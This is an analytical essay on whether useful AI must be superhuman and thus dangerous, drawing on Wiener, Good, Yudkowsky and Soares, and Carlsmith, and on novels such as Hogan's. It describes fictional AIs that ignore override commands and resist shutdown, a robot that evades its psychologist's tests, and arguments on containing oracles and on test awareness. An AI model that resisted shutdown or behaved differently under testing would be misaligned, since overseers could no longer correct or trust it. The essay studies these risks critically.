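# Must AI Be Smarter Than Humans to Be Useful? Capability and Threat in Fiction and Policy

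## The question and its terms

People build artificial intelligence (AI) to do work that would otherwise take human thought. An old argument holds that an AI worth having must think better than people do, and that anything that thinks better than people is a danger to them. If both claims are true, people cannot get the benefits of AI without the danger.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the argument by comparing machines to slaves. He wrote that slavery, apart from its cruelty, contradicts itself because the owner wants a slave who is both clever enough to help and obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He reasoned that a Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up directing his master. He expected machines to come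 closer to the same reversal as they improved.

By writing "complete", Wiener ruled out only a perfect servant. A machine could still be fairly clever and fairly obedient, and he didn't explain how to work out how much of one quality must be given up for more of the other. The comparison also assumes that a machine, like the philosopher, has wishes of its own. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who taught a computer to play checkers, denied this in a reply to *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", though he granted that computers were outgrowing the limits that had reassured Wiener in the early 1950s.

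Wiener also made a separate point that doesn't depend on a machine having a will or a superior mind. A machine no more intelligent than its makers can still act too fast for them to control. Their criticism of what it does may come too late to matter, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Samuel's reply doesn't address this case, because every intention in the factory is the owner's. The owner is still ruined, because the instruction was wrong and the correction came too late.

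In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People would need to invent nothing further, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because the builders must already have a machine docile enough to answer honestly before they can learn from it how to control it.

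Good still wanted the machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more to the world. Good estimated that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

### The argument in steps

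Good also recorded a reason for thinking that only a superior machine is worth the trouble. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but guessed that if anyone could build one, twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. With Wiener's worry added to Bowden's economics, the argument runs like this:

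1. The benefits that matter from AI need thought better than any person's.
2. A system capable of such thought could defeat or harm the people who use it.
3. So an AI system that is useful enough to matter is dangerous.

The conclusion follows only if "thought better than any person's" means the same thing in the first two steps, and its meaning can easily change between them. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is better at that task than any biologist, so someone might well cite it in support of step 1. But AlphaFold cannot plan, persuade or deceive, and step 2 is only plausible for a system that is good at such things. If an argument relies on AlphaFold for step 1 and Good's machine for step 2, the phrase has a different meaning in each step and the conclusion does not follow.

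The "could" in step 2 refers to what a system is able to do, and leaves open whether the system would do it or whether its owners could prevent it. Good accepted something close to all three steps and concluded that people should build the machine and hope it would be docile. Others accept them and conclude that nobody should build it. The numbered argument alone doesn't settle who is right.

### What "useful" can mean

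How strong step 1 is depends on the benefit. It is false for a benefit as small as saving an hour's work. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener named bookkeeping and selling tickets as jobs that computers did better than people, and neither job requires an ultraintelligent machine.

Bowden's economic argument fails here as well. A machine that is only as good as a clerk is worth having if it is cheaper than a clerk, or if its owner can copy it a thousand times. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continues, work that costs a billion dollars in computing today will cost about $250,000 in six years, even if the quality of the thinking does not improve. Good partly anticipated this in an earlier essay, *The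 Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He allowed that machine intelligence might reach a limit, in which case people would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful". These would need a "modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory, and Good expected even them to transform scientific research and trade.

Curing a disease is a harder case. In the same essay, Good expected medicine to leap forward every month once machines cleverer than Newton were working on it. AlphaFold is evidence that a much more limited system can do part of the work. But finding a cure involves many tasks, from understanding what has gone wrong in the body to running trials on patients, and superhuman skill at one of them may be enough for some diseases and useless for others. Step 1 is therefore an empirical claim that could be true of Alzheimer's disease and false of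 malaria.

The argument looks strongest when "useful" means preventing a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. In the online supplement to their book, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* considers an AI used only to persuade world leaders. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if good arguments are enough, people should present them now. If persuading the leaders takes much more than that, the AI's persuasive power is itself dangerous. In this case the skill that would make the AI useful would also make it hard to control, so steps 1 and 2 concern the same ability.

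However, the example suits their case unusually well. Averting some catastrophes doesn't require outmanoeuvring anyone. An AI that helped design a vaccine against a new plague would be working against a virus, and it's much less obvious that an AI able to do that could also defeat its operators.

### Intelligence, generality, autonomy and speed

"Smarter than humans" also runs together several properties that can come apart.

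Intelligence here means how well a system does a task that takes thought. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, was highly intelligent at the board game Go and had no intelligence for anything else. Generality is the range of tasks a system can take on. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was general but not dependable. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it coped with complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but stumbled over simple arithmetic. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person directing each step. Good's homing missile has hardly any intelligence, but once fired it is autonomous and behaves as if it wanted to reach its target. Speed is separate from all three. A current language model can take in several books in seconds, whether or not it understands them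 well.

Some writers draw the first three as overlapping circles and use "artificial general intelligence" only for the area where all three overlap. Speed belongs on the list because of Wiener's factory.

The usual names for kinds of AI system pick out different mixtures of these properties:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | A system built for one task or a small family of tasks | AlphaFold |
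| Tool AI | AI that informs or assists people who decide and act themselves; some authors also require it to be narrow | A program that flags suspect entries for an accountant to check |
| Oracle | A system, possibly superhuman, that only answers questions | A system that answers a chemist's questions and can do nothing else |
| Agent | A system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human involvement | A system that finds a software fault, writes the repair and installs it |
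| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | A system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do | Disputed |
| Superintelligence | A system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks | None in public use |

"Superhuman" is a weaker term than "superintelligent". It means better than the best people at a specific task, so a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

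Definitions of AGI differ so much that whether it exists depends on which one is used. Genewein and colleagues define it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and point out that the first system to do so will already be superhuman at many of them. The management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires more skill across a narrower range of tasks, with AGI matching most human experts across most of the intellectual work people do at a computer. Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare the machine with humans in general. Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar by comparing it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

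### Why "smarter than humans" has no single answer

The models of late 2026 are extremely uneven. AI systems have translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, as Genewein and colleagues recount, and have found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. But models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 such questions, including how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family of closely related questions. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Mollick, who tested Claude Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it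 in November, called it "almost" AGI and thought that simple errors no longer explained where it fell short. These two assessments conflict less than they seem to, since a person using a model for a few weeks is unlikely to notice a fault that appears once in ten tries.

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure it. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores (a measure of how widely people vary). The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average, capped so that one extreme strength cannot dominate the measure. The jaggedness index is the spread of these results across tasks, so a model equally far above people at every task would score zero.

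Their worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that newer ones have long since overtaken. It scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. The mean of the two, 0.49, would make the model modestly smarter than people, which doesn't describe its performance on either test. The model was also compared with experts on the mathematics but with people in general on the puzzles. Anyone who says that a model is or isn't smarter than humans has chosen the tasks and the humans, usually without saying so.

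### Two thresholds

The question should specify the benefit and the harm. The usefulness threshold is the lowest level of capability at which a system delivers a stated benefit. The danger threshold is the lowest level at which a system could do a stated serious harm in a given setting. The definition includes the setting because the same model may be harmless on a disconnected computer but dangerous with an internet connection and a bank account.

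In these terms, the numbered argument claims that, for the benefits that matter, the usefulness threshold is at least as high as the danger threshold. If the usefulness threshold is lower, there is a range of capability in which a system is strong enough to help but too weak to do the harm. Such a system is passively safe, meaning that it is safe whatever its goals are, because it cannot do serious harm. A powerful system that behaves well, or that its owners guard well, may also be safe, but its safety depends on the good behaviour or the guards holding up.

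Showing that useful AI can be weaker than people isn't enough for an optimist, because the danger threshold may be lower still. Wiener's factory did its damage with almost no intelligence. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that the risk of losing control of AI depends on AGI, but argues that other serious risks, most obviously biological weapons, do not. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that systems that speed up research could help someone engineer a pathogen. Jaggedness makes this worse, because a model that miscounts coffee mugs may already be good enough at breaking into computer networks to be dangerous.

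Developers would like to assess a system before it can hurt anyone. One proposal is isolated testing, which means running the system cut off from the outside world before release to learn how it behaves. The obvious difficulty is test awareness. A system that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would outside the test.

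## How novels and stories have posed the trade-off

Novelists explored this trade-off decades before engineers had any system worth testing. James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), which Baen Books reissued as half of *Cyber Rogues* (2015), treats it in unusual detail. Hogan, a British engineer who had worked for Honeywell and the Digital Equipment Corporation, devotes much of the book to computer scientists arguing about what a machine would have to know before anyone could trust it.

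### An accident on the Moon

The story takes place in the middle of the twenty-first century. A computer network named TITAN manages much of the world's business, and hunger and war have largely ended. Its engineers have recently added HESPER, a set of routines that let the network teach itself. A 2024 post on Daily Kos recounts how a survey team on the Moon needs to reshape some ground for an engineering project and asks the network what resources are available. The network does the job itself by bombarding the site with rock from the launcher that normally throws lunar ore into space, and nearly kills people.

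The ground ends up as the surveyors wanted it, but the network had never learned not to drop rocks on a site while people are there, a rule nobody would think to tell a human engineer. A reader's review of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* on LibraryThing calls the network's solution "logical, but not reasonable". As in Wiener's bottle factory, the machine can do harm without a will of its own or a mind better than ours.

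Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist who helped to develop HESPER, has to advise the government on what to do next. Keeping HESPER risks more accidents of this kind, but without it TITAN would fall behind as its tasks get more complicated. Dyer's laboratory is also working on FISE, a program that learns common sense by running the life of a simulated man called Hector, including everyday tasks such as frying an egg. A network with common sense presumably wouldn't bombard surveyors. But it would also be more capable than the current one, and nobody can guarantee that it wouldn't start to protect itself against the people who can switch it off. For TITAN's work, Hogan has put the usefulness threshold above the danger threshold.

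### A station built for a fight

In Hogan's novel, Dyer's solution is to take over one of the giant space stations then under construction and let a computer system run everything on it. The system would be well ahead of TITAN, to preview what TITAN might become in a hundred years. Dyer's superior, Hoestler, objects that the system might go years without developing an urge to survive, and that this wouldn't prove TITAN could never develop one. Dyer replies that they should build the urge in from the start and then attack the system.

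After this reply, the experiment can test what a machine could do if it turned against people, which is what "could" refers to in step 2 of the numbered argument. It can't show how likely a machine is to turn, because Dyer has made sure that this one will resist people.

In Hogan's account, Kim, one of Dyer's researchers, leads the work on the instinct. Her group gives a trial system two sets of tasks and orders it to put one set first, but also gives it a drive to carry out the other. The drive grows stronger whenever a low-priority task is denied computing time. After twenty hours without interference, the system has reversed its priorities. It has stopped doing its main work and ignores override commands, so Kim has to switch off the machine. Dyer is satisfied that they remain in charge as long as they can do that. Kim has watched how fast the system changes and is less sure. She asks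 why anyone would go out of their way "to create an enemy". Dyer answers that they can't know what such a system will do unless they try it.

The station, Janus, is a wheel about a mile and a half across, with towns, farms and lakes on the inside of the rim. Hogan puts roughly 5,000 military volunteers aboard. The computer system, Spartacus, controls automatic factories and repair drones, so it can make parts and alter its own hardware.

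At a briefing before departure, Melvin Krantz, one of the project's leaders, explains to the officers how they will know who has won. Hogan gives Spartacus ten main nodes, and switching these off should shut the system down without making the station uninhabitable. The crew will first cut power to a node through the network's own switches. They expect to lose this round, because Spartacus monitors every switch and can try combinations billions of times faster than they can. They will then cut the power by hand at a substation that has no existing bypass. Spartacus can restore the node only by sending drones to build one, which would mean that it had traced the fault to a physical location.

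If Spartacus just rebuilds the bypass every time, the humans win, because a few thousand people can take a system apart faster than drones can repair it. But Spartacus might infer that whatever keeps cutting the power needs access to the substation, and block the way. The crew would then force a path with drones designed to destroy other drones. If that failed, they would cut all power to Spartacus, while a separate fusion plant kept life support running.

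General Mark Linsay, the station's commander, tells the officers that people could build all of these measures into TITAN. If one of them stops Spartacus, it would stop an equivalent system on Earth. If none does, people will have to accept that no adequate safeguard is feasible for the whole planet, and they will have lost. The plans beyond that point are only meant to save the crew. Ships standing by will fire missiles at the dishes that collect Spartacus's solar power, automatically if they lose contact with the station. As a last resort, everyone will evacuate.

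The plan is good partly because the planners say in advance what would count as losing, which makes a defeat harder to explain away, and because they assume the worst about the machine's goals. Its weak point is applying the results from Janus to Earth. Dyer pitches the station to Hoestler as a way to avoid the problems of scale, but Linsay then relies on the result holding at full scale. Soldiers on Janus can reach all ten nodes and have a spare power plant to keep them breathing. People on Earth would face machinery spread over a planet while depending on it for food and transport.

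A human victory on Janus would therefore be weak evidence that people could control TITAN. A defeat would be more informative, because 5,000 trained people would have lost even though they expected the fight and had fitted the switches themselves. But Spartacus is more advanced than TITAN, so a defeat would suggest that people could not control what TITAN might become, but it would not show whether the existing network was safe.

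The planners also keep the experiment secret. They let Congress believe that the station needs design changes, and they give Dyer's university a false story about where he is going, with a second false story to cover the first. Hogan plays this mostly for comedy, but the experiment is meant to decide whether everyone on Earth should live under a more powerful TITAN, and almost nobody there knows the question is being considered.

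### How the experiment ends

Life on Janus is pleasant at first, which makes a fair case for having such systems. Then the crew starts to interfere. According to the Daily Kos post, Spartacus doesn't understand what is happening and only slowly becomes aware of other actors around it. It tries to carry out its functions, the humans try to stop it, and people begin to die. Krantz had told the officers that Spartacus was very unlikely even to conceive of people as adversaries. A 1991 review on LibraryThing criticizes the novel's planners as far too conservative in their expectations and asks whether they ever read science fiction.

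According to the same review, Linsay's final assault saves lives but doesn't achieve its aim, and a nuclear explosion aboard the station becomes imminent. The explosion is averted because Spartacus comes to see the humans as fellow intelligences. Hogan prepares for this with an earlier scene in which Hector protects his dog in the simulated world. The novel ends with the prospect of an even better future for people and machines together.

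By the planners' own rule, though, the humans had lost. Nobody could use a nuclear bomb to regain control of a network that runs the Earth, so once the crew needed one, the experiment had shown that people could not be sure of switching off such a system. That result should have led the planners to freeze TITAN where it was. The happy ending comes from a change in Spartacus's attitude, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure and nobody on the station had planned. The crew survived because a powerful system behaved well. This happened only once, and the Daily Kos post notes that the story itself presents the outcome as a triumph over nearly impossible odds.

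SFBook's review of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999) criticizes the book for turning into a fight so quickly that it never answers its original question, whether an artificial intelligence would threaten mankind. This is fair, but Dyer's design is as much at fault as Hogan's plotting. Once Dyer had given the machine a survival instinct and ordered the attack, a fight could only show how strong the machine was.

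### Three other versions

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a research base in space chooses to use less safe robots so that its physicists can work. Asimov's robots normally obey a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The physicists sometimes have to work near gamma rays that are harmless in short doses, but the robots keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation destroys the robots' brains. The base therefore obtains a few robots with only the first half of the law. These robots may not injure anyone, but they needn't step in to help. The work goes better until an irritated physicist tells one of them to get lost, and it hides among 62 identical-looking robots that have the full law.

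Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, explains that under the shortened law a robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone's head, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight in time, and then choose not to. Calvin also believes that robots are superior to people and that only the First Law keeps them obedient. Wiener wrote something similar about slaves thirteen years later.

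Her tests fail because the robot understands what she is looking for. When she stages an accident, it runs to help along with all the others. When she puts a seemingly deadly electric barrier in the way, it persuades the others that a robot destroyed on the way can't save anyone, and they all stay where they are. She finally catches it with a trick that depends on something only this robot has learned at the base. Asimov's older story includes the problem of test awareness, which Hogan's leaves out because Spartacus never grasps that it is in an experiment.

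In Frank Herbert's novel *Destination: Void* (1966), the builders move their work to a spaceship after an attempt to create a conscious machine on Earth ends in catastrophe. The crew believe they are going to colonise another star, but the builders expect the living brains that control the ship to fail, forcing the crew to create an artificial consciousness or die. One crew member has secret orders to destroy the ship if the result is dangerous. The crew succeeds, and the new mind is so powerful that it takes them to a habitable planet and requires them to decide how they will worship it. Distance would have protected Earth from a moderately dangerous machine, but it gave the crew no control over this one, and it's doubtful that it made Earth any safer from a mind that could cross space at will.

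Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) questions whether more intelligence makes a machine more useful. The American military builds a series of increasingly intelligent computers to plan its wars. The fourteenth loses interest in strategy and refuses to work for the generals. It ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on human evolution and its own mind. It never attacks its owners, but an earlier, less intelligent model would have served their purposes better. If Lem is right, a stated benefit may have an upper limit of capability as well as a usefulness threshold, because beyond some point the system no longer cares to provide it. The upper limit depends on what the owners wanted the machine for, since philosophers gained from a computer that was no use to the generals.

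### What a story can establish

All four authors imagine a machine that is hard to command, either because of what makes it valuable or because someone has loosened its restraints to get more work out of it. The machines turn out to be a friend, a fugitive, a god and a bored philosopher. The shared premise evidently doesn't determine the outcome, and each author chose their own. Hogan, for example, could have had the crew shut Spartacus down at the first substation without changing its design, but the novel would have lost its final third.

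Most thriller writers face the same pressure, since a safeguard that works on the first day leaves them little story to tell. Publishers also use the threat to sell books. Dark Horse's synopsis for Yukinobu Hoshino's manga adaptation of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* suggests that Spartacus might "take the fight to Earth". The number of fictional machines that turn on their makers is therefore good evidence of readers' tastes, but not of how likely real machines are to do the same.

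Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that people who open a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* treat a film as if it were a historical case. Even those who then say the real future will be different tend to stay too close to the film they started from.

Detail makes the problem worse. In a 1983 paper on probability judgments, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in the coming year. They asked others about a California earthquake causing such a flood. The second group gave the higher probability, although any flood that fit the second description would also fit the first. A novel adds such detail for hundreds of pages. Krantz's briefing makes the Janus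 experiment easier to picture and therefore to believe in, but each added step makes that exact course of events less likely.

Fiction supports a claim better when the claim is only that something is possible, or that two aims conflict. Calvin's falling weight, for instance, is a counterexample to the designers' belief that a robot forbidden to injure people would be harmless even if it had no duty to rescue them. Readers can check the reasoning for themselves, and it would be just as sound if nobody ever built a robot. Hoestler's objection to Dyer is likewise a correct point about what an uneventful test can prove, and it applies to tests outside novels. Neither passage shows how often a real robot would exploit such a gap, or how often an uneventful test would mislead.

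### How stories reach the public and governments

Stories can still shape what people expect. In *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018), the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reported on workshops it had held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. It found that popular English-language portrayals of AI lean towards utopia or disaster and dwell on machines with human bodies. The report accepted that such stories can inspire researchers and help people think about the ethics of AI, but raised the concern that they can also create false hopes and draw public debate towards robot rebellions and away from more immediate problems.

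In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who contributed to that report, identify four hopes, each with a matching fear, in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then stop needing one another. The last pair, which Hogan wrote about, is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others and the fear that it will then rise against its owners. Cave and Dihal argue that each hope contains the conditions for its fear, and that the difference between the two depends largely on control. Their sample came mostly from the English-speaking West, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

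Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then asked 1,078 people in Britain how they felt about these eight ideas, and reported the results in *"Scary Robots"* (2019). Only two of the ideas, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. Many people also felt they had no influence over how AI would develop. The survey shows that the public shares the storytellers' worries, but not whether the stories caused them, since authors also write about what people already fear.

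Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter examined political effects more directly in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). In their survey of Americans, people who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is also a correlation, and people who dislike such weapons may remember the films better or choose to watch more of them.

Governments sometimes use fiction deliberately. The British government's publications site carries *Stories From Tomorrow*, a collection by P. W. Singer and August Cole intended to explore new technology through what they call "useful fiction".

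The clearest case of a story affecting policy came about by accident. As the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016), in June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. A few days later Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like that could really happen. Vessey looked into the security of real computers and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

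## The case that useful AI must be superhuman and therefore dangerous

In his novel, Hogan chose to make TITAN dangerous before it became useful enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that real AI has the same problem, at least for the task he considers most important. He set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and developed it with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is very hard to build an AI powerful enough to help but weak enough to be passively safe.

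"Help" has a special meaning here. It means preventing anyone from building an AI that would kill everyone.

### Why the help has to be so large

Yudkowsky starts from competition between developers. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. A careful developer could build only a system too weak to be dangerous, but that wouldn't stop the others from building stronger ones.

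He concludes that the leading developer must use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop everyone else. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power the real act would take. MIRI's later edition of *AGI Ruin* changes the term to "pivotal use" but keeps the argument.

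Yudkowsky's central claim is that "there are no pivotal weak acts". If ordinary ability were enough for a pivotal act, he argues, people could perform one now. They can't, because their opponents are about as able as they are and don't want to be stopped. The AI would have to do something its makers could not have worked out, and Yudkowsky thinks no such system is weak enough to be safe. He compares it to the core of a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable.

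This argument is too quick, because people can fail at a task for lack of time, money or staff, as well as for lack of intelligence. Ten million tireless AI assistants of ordinary ability could check every line of code in the world's power stations, which no government could afford to pay people to do. They might not be passively safe, but none of them would need to think better than a person.

Yudkowsky also explains why the developer can't just train a powerful system to behave. Training works by correcting mistakes, and a system able to overpower its operators may leave nobody to correct it. The developer has to train a weaker system and rely on it to keep behaving well as it becomes more capable. Researchers call getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend "alignment". Yudkowsky doesn't demand perfect alignment, and would accept a system that performed a pivotal act with a less than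 fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Persuasion, proofs and chess

Years ago, senior people in the industry suggested to Yudkowsky and Soares that companies could keep building stronger AI but use it only in ways that seem harmless. One idea was an AI that would persuade world leaders to ban dangerous AI development. It would only talk, so it would need no robots or laboratory.

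*If Anyone Builds It* replies that this task is much harder than it sounds. Once one leader had come out of a meeting with the AI holding completely different views, others would refuse to go in. To succeed, the AI would have to predict how many different people might react to each thing it wrote, and find a path to an outcome they were all trying to avoid. It would therefore have to be able to think at least the thoughts that people can think. Developers grow such a system through training rather than assembling it part by part, so they can't restrict this ability to politicians. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to training an AI to drive red cars and then being surprised that it can drive blue ones. They don't have to show that the AI would have hostile goals, since passive safety can't depend on its goals.

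A politician who is unmoved by today's arguments may change position after seeing new evidence, such as an experiment in which an AI deceives its operators. An AI could help run such an experiment without being persuasive, so presenting good arguments now and building a dangerously persuasive AI are not the only options.

The second example is an AI that only proves mathematical statements. In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei describe an oracle in a shielded box that receives a statement and may output only a formal proof of it. A simple program checks the proof, reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then deletes it. People never read the proof, so the oracle has almost no way to influence them. Yudkowsky and alexei accept that people might be able to contain such a system even if it were superhuman at mathematics. But they object that nobody has a plan for saving the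 world that requires only knowing which statements are provable.

An obvious suggestion is to have the oracle prove that some other AI is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "I am safe to use" isn't a mathematical statement, and that anyone who could turn it into one would probably understand intelligence well enough to build a safe AI without the proof. The second claim is weaker than the first, because a statement can be much easier to write than to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

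Others have suggested a worldwide regime that allows only proof-finding AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think this might work, but then the regime would be preventing the catastrophe and the AI would contribute nothing. They accuse people who make such proposals of a "shell game", in which they describe an AI confined to a narrow domain when asked about danger but imagine an almost unconfined one when asked about benefits.

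Yudkowsky doesn't insist on step 2 of the numbered argument, that a system with superhuman thought could defeat its users, for this example. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him from a debate with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, saying that if a single machine-readable proof would save the world, "I would pivot there!" He thought a system might become superhuman at proving theorems by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns and searching deeply, without becoming an agent. But he denies that the proofs would be useful enough.

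The third example concerns economic value. Computers overtook people at chess in the 1990s, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but this had little effect on the economy. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, made people expect enormous economic change. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to generality. Deep Blue could only play chess, while a chatbot has to handle almost any topic people discuss. They expect an AI that could reshape the world by itself to be more general still.

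But chess was never worth much to the economy, whether people or machines played it. A fairer comparison would be between ChatGPT and a valuable narrow system, such as AlphaFold. General systems also aren't necessarily dangerous, since GPT-3 was general and could barely do arithmetic. The example does support the narrower claim that a company looking for the largest market has good reason to build general systems.

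### Comparing the thresholds

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems could greatly improve people's ability to deal with dangerous AI, but could not take control from humanity given the precautions in place. Yudkowsky's argument supports what Carlsmith calls the "no sweet spot" view, that no such range exists. Carlsmith doesn't think it is clear whether that view is right.

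Suppose that capability runs from 0 to 100. The numbers in this table are imaginary and serve only to show how the comparison works.

| Task and setting | Serious harm | Usefulness threshold | Danger threshold | Safe and useful range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning a pharmacist about dangerous combinations of drugs | Killing patients | 20 | 60 | 20 up to 60 |
| Correcting the prescriptions without asking the pharmacist | Killing patients | 20 | 5 | None |
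| Stopping every rival AI developer against their will | Overpowering governments | 90 | 70 | None |
| The same, after governments improve their computer security | Overpowering governments | 90 | 80 | None |
| Helping inspectors to enforce an existing treaty against dangerous AI, with the improved security | Overpowering governments | 50 | 80 | 50 up to 80 |

A pharmacy system that can only give warnings would have to mislead a trained person repeatedly to kill patients, which takes some skill. Once it can change prescriptions itself, a clumsy error is enough. The software is the same in both rows, but the danger threshold falls from 60 to 5 because the hospital lets it do more.

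Stopping every rival has a high usefulness threshold because the rivals resist. Better security raises the danger threshold, and Carlsmith points out that AI can help provide it, but with these numbers the danger threshold still falls short of the usefulness threshold. A treaty makes more difference because governments have already done the hardest part, so the AI's job is easier. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that the treaty saves the world in this case, though the AI would still be useful to the inspectors.

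But a single scale hides much of what people disagree about. *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), written by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives each ability its own scale. A system for finding drugs might need great skill in chemistry but very little in persuasion or computer engineering. If some combination of abilities is enough to provide the benefit but not enough to cause the harm, a system could be superhuman at chemistry and still be passively safe.

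The comparison with red and blue cars implies that developers cannot separate abilities in this way. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI* (2017), had already warned that limiting an AI to one domain is harder than it looks, because skill in that domain can often come from more general abilities. But the cars are an unusually easy case, since paint makes no difference to driving. Chemistry and persuasion have much less in common, although finding security flaws to repair them and finding them to break in are nearly the same skill.

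Mateusz calls domains "high-risk" when their beneficial and harmful abilities are hard to separate, and considers such domains common, with medical research as one example. Mateusz also rules out handing AI safety research as a whole to an AI, because people understand it too poorly to set limits on the system, though an AI might do parts of it that people can check. Someone who believes safe and useful systems exist can therefore agree with Yudkowsky about the task he cares about most.

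### A weaker claim

*There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* argues, more plausibly, that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another that achieves more of it unsafely. For example, a courier who keeps to the speed limit might deliver a hundred parcels a day, while a reckless one delivers a hundred and ten.

Part of this is true by definition. Safe agents are a subset of all agents, so the best agent overall must do at least as well as the best safe one. The claim that an unsafe agent does better needs two further assumptions. The first is that an agent can achieve the goal to a greater or lesser degree, unlike the goal of proving a particular theorem. The second is that some harmful option, such as seizing resources or skipping a safety check, brings the agent closer to the goal. The post doesn't prove that these assumptions usually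 hold. A footnote says only that one could probably define the terms precisely, in a way that fits most of their ordinary uses, and show that the claim is true.

Even if unsafe agents are more capable than safe ones, a safe agent may still be far more capable than usefulness requires. That difference in capability would suggest why a developer with a safe and useful system might still pursue an unsafe one, if anyone can build it. The post recommends finding out where AI experiments become unsafe and convincing the few leading developers not to go past that point.

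A reader replied that this misses the hardest part of the problem. The reader wrote that there is probably a level of capability below which every agent is essentially safe and above which more and more agents are unsafe. The reader guessed that this level is not far above an average human but gave no evidence. Its location matters because a system at that level could already do most office work.

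### Which AI the argument covers

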